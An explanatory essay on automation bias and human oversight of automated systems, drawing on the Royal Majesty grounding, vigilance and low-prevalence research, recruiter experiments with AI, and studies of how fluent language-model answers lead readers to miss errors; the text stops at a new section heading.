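# Automation bias and the human capacity to interrupt automated systems

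## What automation bias is and what a human check requires

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of one, instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying pilots and cockpit computers. It can arise wherever a person supervises a machine that is usually right, whether on a ship's bridge, in a pathology laboratory, in a partly automated car, or at a screen where an AI agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks) is running commands. This person, the overseer, is responsible for monitoring the system and intervening when it errs. Many safety arrangements assume that the overseer will do so.

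### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On June 10, 1995, the passenger ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought they were about 17 miles away. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the ship's owner traces the error to a loose cable. About 52 minutes out of port, the GPS receiver lost its antenna connection and switched to dead reckoning, estimating position from speed and heading alone. The autopilot wasn't programmed to detect the switch, and it stopped correcting for wind, current and sea. Its alarm was meant to sound if the GPS position and its own dead-reckoned estimate differed by more than 200 metres. But because the receiver was dead-reckoning too, the two estimates agreed and the alarm stayed off.

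The officers had other evidence. At about 7 p.m. the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar and thought it was the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a shoal well to the west. He did not confirm it by eye, and later said the information on the central console had made this unnecessary. On the next watch the second officer could not find the next buoy in the lanes. Lookouts then reported tower lights, a flashing red light, and blue and white water ahead. He acknowledged the reports but took no action. He could have checked Loran-C, a radio navigation system separate from GPS, which he knew to be accurate in those waters. Nobody died, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

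The case contains most of what the vocabulary of the field has to separate. An omission error is a failure to notice or act on a problem because the automation did not flag it, and the undetected loss of GPS was one. A commission error means acting on a wrong automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. The second officer made one when he held to the displayed track while lookouts described a coastline. (A position display is not quite a recommendation, but on that bridge it worked as an instruction to carry on.)

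Complacency means monitoring automation less closely than its actual failure rate and the stakes require. It describes how people monitor a system, so it can continue for years without an accident. Overreliance is a looser term for depending on a system more than its performance justifies. The NTSB's finding of probable cause listed "overreliance" alongside the owner's failure to train the officers and deficiencies in the design of the bridge system. Automation bias does not explain everything, such as why the second officer told the master he had seen the missing buoy when the master called to ask about it.

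### Where the terms come from

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, developed the idea of automation bias together. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes their four years of work on the concern that cockpit computer aids, which airlines install to reduce human error, might create new kinds of error. One early experiment tested whether omission errors were just ordinary inattention, and found that inattention did not fully explain them. Students with a monitoring aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students with no aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six.

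Skitka's definition of a commission error covers people who never look for contrary evidence and people who, like the second officer, see it and discount it. In a recent police case, the decisive evidence came out only after an arrest. Facial recognition software in West Fargo, North Dakota, identified a Tennessee woman, Angela Lipps, as a possible match for someone withdrawing money with a fake military ID. A Fargo detective then checked the match against the surveillance material, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). Biometric Update, a trade news site, reports that her lawyer eventually asked for her bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. By then she had spent months in jail. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, lists more than a dozen wrongful arrests that followed police reliance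 on such software. A human comparison of faces is a weak check here because the software has already searched for people who look alike. Bank records are a better check because they have nothing to do with faces.

Researchers define automation bias and complacency differently. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tie automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice, so they would class what Skitka would call an omission error as complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats the two as overlapping, with attention central to both. That seems right for the Royal Majesty, where poor monitoring and bad decisions made each other worse. The differences matter more in measurement. Aubreville (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, counted only cases where pathology experts abandoned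 their own correct judgement after wrong AI advice, and found a rate of 7%. This kind of count leaves out experts who would have been wrong anyway and problems on which the software gave no advice.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, two researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), distinguished four ways people deal with automation. "Use" is voluntarily switching automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly because of false alarms. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever remains. The scheme is useful partly because it includes the failure of trusting a system too little, which can also be dangerous, as when an officer ignores a working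 GPS.

### What automation leaves to people

The idea that operators are left with whatever designers cannot automate goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks that predates the term "automation bias". Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described designers who consider operators unreliable and try to remove them. Because these designers don't know how to automate everything, the operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, usually including watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

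Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without practice, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. A takeover is usually needed because something has gone wrong, which is when the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information.

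Bainbridge thought monitoring was harder than it looks. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she wrote that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not guarantee attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

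Bainbridge argued that when engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person, on more variables and by more exact criteria, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear on what basis it can accept or reject them. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

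The paper is mostly argument, though it cites studies, and its impossibility claim is too strong as a general rule because checking a result can be far easier than producing it. The claim is strongest where no independent source exists, or where using one takes longer than the process allows. The officers on the Royal Majesty could not have reproduced the GPS receiver's calculations, but any of them could have checked its position against Loran-C or a buoy. The check would have taken little effort, and they did not make it. Bainbridge's observations about attention and practice explain that better than her point about judgement does.

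### Degrees of automation

The difficulty of overseeing a machine depends on which parts of the work it does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each of these to a different degree, from not at all to completely. A hospital might buy software that sharpens a scan, marks a suspicious patch on it, or recommends a biopsy, and each leaves the doctor with different work to do. On the Royal Majesty, the machines found the ship's position and steered, while the officers chose the route.

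The likely error depends on what is automated. Software that gathers or analyses information can fail by showing nothing, which can lead to omission errors, while software that recommends an action can lead to commission errors. Automating the action itself changes what happens when the person does nothing. If software only recommends a biopsy, none is done until a doctor agrees. An autopilot keeps steering until somebody objects, so an overseer who hesitates is in effect approving its course.

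Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation in 1978 for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's scales for AI agents back to it. One of these, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), has five levels named after the user's role. An operator directs every action. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, and a consultant gives expertise and preferences when the agent asks. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. An observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The paper lists preventing disengagement and "meaningless approvals" as an open design problem for the approver level. An observer gets no approval requests and has to find faults unprompted.

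### When to respond

An overseer rarely sees a fault directly. They usually see a possible sign of one, such as a gauge that reads a little high or a buoy that is out of place, and it might mean nothing. Signal detection theory, which came out of research on the senses, is a simple model of such decisions. If there is a fault, responding is a hit and not responding is a miss. If there is no fault, responding is a false alarm and not responding is a correct rejection. *Beyond detection rate* explains that the observer responds whenever the evidence passes a certain level, called the criterion or threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms.

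Where people put the threshold is separate from how well they can tell a fault from normal running. The second quantity is sensitivity, written d′. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the usual formula:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve. Better displays or training can raise d′, but telling people to be more careful may only move the threshold.

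The best threshold depends on how common faults are and on what each outcome costs or gains. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses these quantities, together with sensitivity, to calculate it. If correct responses cost nothing, the rule reduces to

β* = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the probability of a fault. The overseer should respond once the evidence is at least β* times as likely under a fault as under normal running.

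An invented example illustrates how this affects the overseer of a reliable machine. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and d′ is 2, which is fairly good. If one case in 100 is faulty, β* is 1, and the ideal overseer catches about 84% of faults and raises a false alarm in about 16% of normal cases. If the machine improves until one case in 1,000 is faulty, β* rises to about 10. The ideal overseer, with the same eyesight and display, then catches about 44% of faults and raises a false alarm in fewer than 2% of normal cases.

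A low rate of intervention does not prove complacency, because a sensible person would also intervene rarely when faults are rare and the evidence is ambiguous. Complacency means intervening less than that person would, so measuring it requires knowing the failure rate and the harm done by missed faults and needless interventions. On the Royal Majesty, checking was clearly justified. Looking at Loran-C takes a few seconds, a grounding costs millions, and shallow water ahead of a ship that is supposedly in a traffic lane is strong evidence of a fault. The example also shows why it should take much less evidence to justify a check than an emergency stop, since a needless stop may do more harm.

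### Five steps from a fault to a stop

Detection is only part of the job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task and lists the requirements for intervention separately: the opportunity, capability and resources to stop, override or modify what the system does. To override is to replace or reject a system's output or action with a human decision. Interrupt capacity covers the whole sequence. It is the ability of a person or organisation to notice a fault, decide to intervene, and stop or correct the system before harm is done. It breaks down into five steps:

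1. Look. Somebody has to attend to the system, or to the world it acts on, while the fault is visible.
2. Notice that something is off.
3. Check the suspicion against evidence that does not come from the same system.
4. Decide to intervene, which takes authority as well as judgement.
5. Stop or correct the system in time.

The Royal Majesty's lookouts looked, noticed and reported. The sequence failed at the check, because the second officer did not consult Loran-C, the chart or a longer radar range. Nobody on the bridge got as far as making a decision, so the ship's ability to turn made no difference.

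Because each step depends on the one before, the probabilities multiply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time given that the previous one did. The overseer then stops 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the faults. If noticing falls to 40%, the total falls to about 16%, and halving the success rate of any other step would have the same effect. Even if noticing were perfect and the other four steps stayed at 80%, the overseer would stop only about 41% of faults. To stop 90%, every step would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

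Eighty per cent may be too high for some of these steps. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged AI outputs. People caught 36.7% of the AI's errors when working alone and 20.6% with an AI assistant. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because the assistant helped them judge the correct outputs. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would therefore have missed the drop in errors caught.

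In practice the steps also influence one another, so changing one number may change the other four. A more sensitive alarm makes people notice more, but if most of its alerts are false, people may stop checking them. An overseer who doubts that anyone would act on a report has less reason to look, and a tired overseer does worse at every step.

A slow fault gives the overseer more than one chance to stop it. If each attempt had a 33% chance of success and the attempts were independent, two attempts would stop about 55% of faults. The Royal Majesty's officers had at least five cues: a buoy to confirm, a buoy that never appeared, and three reports from the lookouts. But their attempts were not independent, because they already believed the position on the console when each new cue came.

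## How reliable automation reduces monitoring

Overseers have to check an automated system before they can stop a fault, but checking takes time from their other work. A pilot has an aircraft to fly, and a programmer who hands one job to an AI agent often starts on another. When the automation is reliable, overseers who check it almost always find nothing wrong.

Attention moves away gradually, without anyone having to decide to stop monitoring. A new overseer checks often because they don't yet know how the system behaves. When the checks find nothing, the overseer starts to look less often and more briefly. If the system is right 99% of the time, skipping a check has no bad consequences 99 times in 100, whereas neglecting other work usually shows at once. An overseer who rarely looks also misses the errors that would have given them a reason to look more, so they remember the system as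 more reliable than it is.

### The flight simulation experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people detect fewer automation failures when the automation's reliability is constant. Forty people flew a simulation on a PC in four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. The computer missed some malfunctions, which the person was supposed to catch. For some people, the share that the computer caught stayed constant at either a high or a low level, while for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group were detecting substantially fewer of the computer's failures than people in the variable group.

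*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the task in more detail and reports results from 24 adults. Each of four gauges had a pointer that wobbled around the middle of its scale. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one of the pointers shifted off centre. If the computer detected the shift, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key. The computer caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions at its better setting and 9 at its worse one. People whose computer alternated between the two settings were detecting over 80% of the malfunctions it missed after the fourth ten-minute block. Detection stayed low among people whose computer remained at one setting, although both groups had done well when they monitored the gauges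 without the computer.

Surprisingly, which computer people had made no significant difference within the constant group. They supervised the one that missed seven malfunctions in sixteen about as badly as the one that missed two, although nobody should trust a monitor that misses seven. Parasuraman and his co-workers explained this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which people form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and the view becomes more fixed each time the device behaves in the same way. If that is right, consistency matters at least as much as reliability. But the experiment compared only two fairly unreliable computers, so it doesn't show whether people would monitor a 99.9% reliable system even less.

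For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters shut off the computer's monitoring to simulate a catastrophic failure. The constant group improved but never caught up with the other group.

The 1993 paper also includes a condition in which watching the gauges was the only task. People in that condition detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. They could read the display, so people in the main experiment missed failures because they were busy with something else. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes more generally that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

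In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, complacency and automation bias both come from an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation. An operator who monitors an erratic machine well on a quiet shift could therefore monitor a steady one badly on a busy shift. If experts are affected too, a manager can't do much about this by using more experienced operators. The manager can take other tasks away from the operator, but this gives up much of the labour the automation was meant to save.

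### Long watches and rare faults

People with no other tasks still face the half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge described. The longer people watch for rare signals, the fewer they detect, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Researchers have observed it in people who monitor computer networks for intrusions, run semi-automated trains and control industrial processes. The good single-task results in the flight simulation don't contradict this, since the sessions were short and the gauges moved often. In the 1992 version, even the better computer left a malfunction for the person to catch every five minutes on average, while the overseer of a mature system might wait months for one.

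People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even if they are actively looking for one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, were concerned with tasks such as finding knives in luggage and tumours in mammograms. When they cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to the figures in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This low-prevalence effect matters for automation because every improvement in a system's reliability makes its errors rarer.

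The effect also appears outside laboratory studies of students. In the mammography study *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, clinicians missed cancers at 1% prevalence that they found at 50%. They believed they were doing their real job when the rare cancers came up, so if anything they should have been more motivated to find them. Detection rates fell much further in a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players' unfamiliarity with the rarest items may explain some of that gap.

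When targets are rare, people can still tell them apart from other items about as well, but they want more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the decision threshold (1.8 standard deviations) and no reliable change in sensitivity. Part of this shift is sensible, since the ideal threshold also rises as targets become rarer. People may also stop searching sooner.

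The size of the shift is uncertain. Smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects had enough data to include. The shift was also larger when experimenters gave feedback after every trial. A participant who hears "correct" after each empty bag soon learns that targets are rare. Most overseers get no such feedback, so Caruso and colleagues think laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem. Professional searchers showed no reliable advantage over novices.

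*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) showed that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that many of the resulting misses are easy to prevent if people can correct a response. This helps a screener who can call a bag back more than someone who has just let an AI agent delete a database. Other remedies have mostly disappointed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a paper on planting test targets among the real cases, describes the effect as stubborn and notes that it affects radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

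A common response to missed errors is to add reviewers. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested how well this works for people who label images to train AI systems. They reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though the experimenters had stated the proportion in advance. A majority vote of seven students did slightly worse than a single student.

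If each person is right with probability q, and errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is larger than q when q is above one half and smaller when q is below it. Three people who each miss 30% of targets would miss 21.6% by majority vote, while three who each miss 51.1% would miss 51.6%. If any one of the latter three could raise the alarm, and their errors really were independent, the group would miss about 13% of targets but raise more false alarms.

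Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. They kept the share of cancerous cells in the unlabelled images at 20%, but changed it in the practice images that came with feedback. Making half of the practice images cancerous reduced misses, and so did asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. The improvement carried over to neural networks they trained on the labels. Without such measures, an AI trained on the labels can learn to miss what the labellers missed, and another overseer then has to catch those errors.

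### When a check is worth its cost

Since checking takes time, it's possible to do too much of it. A simple rule compares what a check saves on average with what it costs. An overseer should check when

p × d × L > c

where p is the system's error rate, d is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L is the loss from an uncaught error, and c is the cost of checking. (This d is a plain probability, unlike the d′ of signal detection theory.)

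If d is 0.8, L is 100 and c is 1, checking is worthwhile when more than 1.25% of outputs are wrong. The table shows a system that improves while its overseer applies the rule. Total cost is the cost of any checking plus the average loss from uncaught errors.

| Error rate (p) | p × d × L | Does the overseer check? | Outputs with an uncaught error | Total cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.00 | Yes | 1.0% | 2.0 |
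| 1.3% | 1.04 | Yes | 0.26% | 1.26 |
| 1.2% | 0.96 | No | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| 0.2% | 0.16 | No | 0.2% | 0.2 |

When the error rate falls from 5% to 1.2%, slightly more errors get through because the overseer stops checking, but total cost still falls from 2.0 to 1.2. A hospital that counted only the errors that reached patients would think the new system worse. If L includes everything that matters about an error, total cost is the better measure. An overseer who knows these numbers and bears all the costs will never be worse off with a more reliable system, because the costs of checking and of not checking both fall as p falls, and the overseer can choose whichever is lower.

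The low-prevalence effect complicates this, because as errors become rarer (lower p), a check is also less likely to catch each one (lower d). With a miss rate of 7%, d is 0.93 and checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above about 1.1%. With a miss rate of 30%, d is 0.70 and that threshold rises to about 1.4%.

### Whether reduced monitoring is a mistake

The human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used this kind of reasoning against the early research on complacency. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears, so a missed fault does not prove complacency, and neither does a low rate of intervention. People are complacent only if they look less often than an ideal overseer would. In the example, when the error rate is 1.2%, an overseer is right never to check, even though more errors get through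 than if they always checked.

This objection has some force against the flight simulation. Missing a malfunction there had little consequence because the fault corrected itself after ten seconds, and in the 1992 version the experimenters had told people to focus on the other two tasks. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model that assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in such a simulation. In this model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. When applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

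Still, optimal sampling doesn't easily explain the difference between the two main groups in the 1992 experiment. They had the same instructions and tasks, and the same average failure rate, because half of the constant group had the better computer and half had the worse one. If both groups had sampled optimally, they should have detected about the same number of failures, unless changing reliability is itself a reason to look more often. It may be, since someone who doesn't know the current failure rate learns something from each look. Moray and Inagaki seem right about what it takes to prove complacency, but that doesn't show that people monitor as much as they should.

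Outside the laboratory, reduced monitoring is most clearly a mistake when the overseer bears the cost of checking, c, and other people bear the loss from an error, L. Suppose the overseer bears only 10 of a loss of 100. They will now check only if the error rate is above 12.5%. At an error rate of 5%, skipping the check saves them 0.6 per output but raises the total cost to everyone by 3.0. A better system can also now raise the total cost. If the error rate improves from 13% to 12%, this overseer stops checking, and the total cost rises from 3.6 to 12.0. In the West Fargo case, a more thorough check would have taken the police some hours, and Angela Lipps spent months in jail.

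The overseer may also misjudge the system's error rate. A system that errs 3% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of producing 100 correct outputs in a row, so such a run is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. To rule out an error rate above 1.25% with the same confidence, the overseer would need about 240 correct outputs in a row and would have to check each one without making a mistake.

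A correct estimate can go out of date when a developer updates the system or people start using it for something new. If the error rate in the example goes back up to 5% and the overseer, out of habit, still does not check, the cost is 5.0 per output instead of 2.0. Some checks are therefore worth making even when the errors they catch don't justify the effort, because they let the overseer detect changes in p.

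### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known test of these ideas with AI is *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School. It starts with a model of someone who has to accept or reject a job candidate. They can follow a machine's signal for free, or find out the right answer for certain at a cost C. They investigate only if the signal leaves the chance that the candidate is good between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, for instance, that range is 10% to 90%. A more precise machine leaves fewer candidates in that range, so people investigate less, and the joint accuracy of person and machine can fall. Joint accuracy is perfect when the machine is useless, because people investigate every candidate, and perfect when the machine is infallible, but lower in between.

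Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each candidate's mathematical ability. The recruiters earned about $40 an hour on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told them its accuracy. They first judged 12 applications with feedback, four alone and eight with the AI's recommendations, and then the 32 that counted. After he excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, 5,184 judgements remained. The figures in the table are his estimated effects added to the averages for recruiters without AI.

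| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions | Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| About 75% | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| About 85% | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, although they did not click on reliably more information. But recruiters with the 85% AI were not noticeably quicker than those with no AI, since the difference of 1.4 seconds is well within the noise. "Falling asleep" is therefore slightly misleading, because the weaker AI seems to have made people work harder than they would have alone.

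The result for accuracy is much weaker. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 article from Dell'Acqua's own institution, calls the results "clear and striking" and reports that recruiters with the worse AI outperformed those with the better one. The gap in correct decisions was one percentage point, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.52). The gap in the confidence-weighted score was about 0.2 points, on the edge of statistical significance. The article also repeats the claim that recruiters with the worse AI improved over time, but the estimated benefit of having the worse AI was almost the same in the first and second halves of the task.

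The economist Jason Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic that the differences in time and effort would. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) points out that the descriptions of the two systems differed in wording as well as percentage. One system was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other to have performed "well" and made "some mistakes", so recruiters may have been responding to that. He also notes that the 85% AI would have done better alone. Recruiters who used it were right only 74.4% of the time, so they must have overturned at least one in eight of its correct recommendations.

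Both Dell'Acqua's model and the formula for checking leave out this drawback. They assume that a check never turns a right answer into a wrong one, which is reasonable when the overseer has better evidence than the system, such as a radio fix or a bank record. These recruiters had only a few lines of a CV, so more effort did not obviously improve their decisions. The extra effort prompted by the weaker AI also faded, from about 12 seconds per application in the first half of the task to about 8 in the second.

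## How fluent output hides errors

An overseer who checks an output still has to notice its errors. Someone checking text from a language model (an AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) may have pages to read. Readers judge a text partly by how well it reads, but that is a poor guide to whether a language model's output is correct.

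### How people notice an error

An error is easiest to notice when it conflicts with something the reader knows or expects, as when the expected buoy never appeared on the Royal Majesty's route. But people can miss an error even when they know the facts. When a researcher asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people who know the story of Noah answer "two". Moses fits the question so well that they never check the name against the story they know.

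When nothing conflicts, people rely more on how easy the material is to take in. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and people often treat it as a sign of truth. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones about as often as chance. The habit makes some sense, because familiar claims are easier to read and a claim people have often heard is more likely to be true than one they haven't. They go wrong because they can't easily tell whether the ease comes from familiarity or from the colour of the text.

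People have a related feeling about their own answers. Valerie Thompson, a psychologist at the University of Saskatchewan, and her colleagues asked people to give the first answer that came to mind, rate how right it felt, and then take as long as they liked to reconsider. When this "feeling of rightness" was weak, people thought for longer and changed their answers more often. The feeling tended to be strong when the first answer came quickly. People are therefore least likely to reconsider the answers that come most easily, whether or not those answers are correct.

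Clumsy writing is another clue to possible errors, because people who don't understand a subject usually struggle to write smoothly about it. Misspelt terms and vague passages therefore prompt a reader to check the content more closely.

### Why the clues fail with language models

A language model's wrong answers are written as fluently as its right ones. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, describe errors that "sound fluent and convincing". Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* compares the model to a doctor who has never encountered a body but has read millions of patient reports and learned how a diagnosis typically sounds. A patient could not detect this doctor's mistakes by listening for hesitation.

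As a hypothetical example, suppose that one in five reports from a human team is wrong, and that 60% of the wrong reports are clumsily written, compared with 10% of the correct ones. A clumsy report then has a 60% chance of being wrong, and a polished one has a 10% chance. As a detector of errors, clumsiness has a d′ of about 1.5. If a language model takes over the writing, with the same error rate but no clumsy reports, d′ falls to zero. Every polished report then has a 20% chance of being wrong, twice what a reader used to the human team's reports would expect.

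Readers can still notice an error when it conflicts with what they know, but people often consult a language model about things they don't know. A feeling of difficulty should warn them that they don't know enough about the subject. If the model answers at once, they may never have that feeling.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested what happens to people's readiness to admit ignorance. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. They could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. (Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often got the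 easier ones right but all failed on the hardest.)

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The second experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as supplying answers to questions people would otherwise have declined.

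Financial incentives helped a little. When people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, they asked the AI less often and 17% of their answers were correct, but they still declined only 2% of the time. By these figures, they lost an average of about 6 cents a question, while people with the same incentives and no AI lost about 1 cent. When the experimenters repeated the payment rule before every question, people declined 8% of questions with AI and 41% without it.

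Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond. They acknowledge other explanations, such as trust in the AI or a feeling that committing to an answer now has less of a downside. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody received the same wrong answer written clumsily. The AI was also wrong nearly all the time, so the experiments don't show how much less often people say "I don't know" when the advice is usually good.

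### Length, confident wording and citations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the form of the answers. Their 301 participants each read answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 answered the multiple-choice questions, which covered school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered the trivia questions. All three models are now old. The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence, which participants never saw, from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers.

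A statistic called AUC measures how well these judgements separated right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence therefore held useful information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the reader.

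In further experiments, the researchers had the models write each explanation in one of nine styles, which combined three levels of certainty (unsure, somewhat sure or sure) with three lengths (long, short or no explanation). For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

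Processing fluency in the narrow sense doesn't explain this result very well, since 115 words take more effort to read than nine. Readers more likely treated length as evidence of knowledge, as they might with a human expert who had a lot to say. They may treat references the same way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A citation can be a much better clue than style because it can lead to independent evidence, but only if the reader opens it.

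Confident wording also had a strong effect. Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with low-confidence answers. In this subset, people's confidence better matched how often the answers were right, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so readers can use hedges that reflect the model's confidence.

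But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Most had no specialist knowledge, so a warning that an answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one. The same warning would be more useful to an overseer who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

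### Persuasion by an assistant that is always wrong

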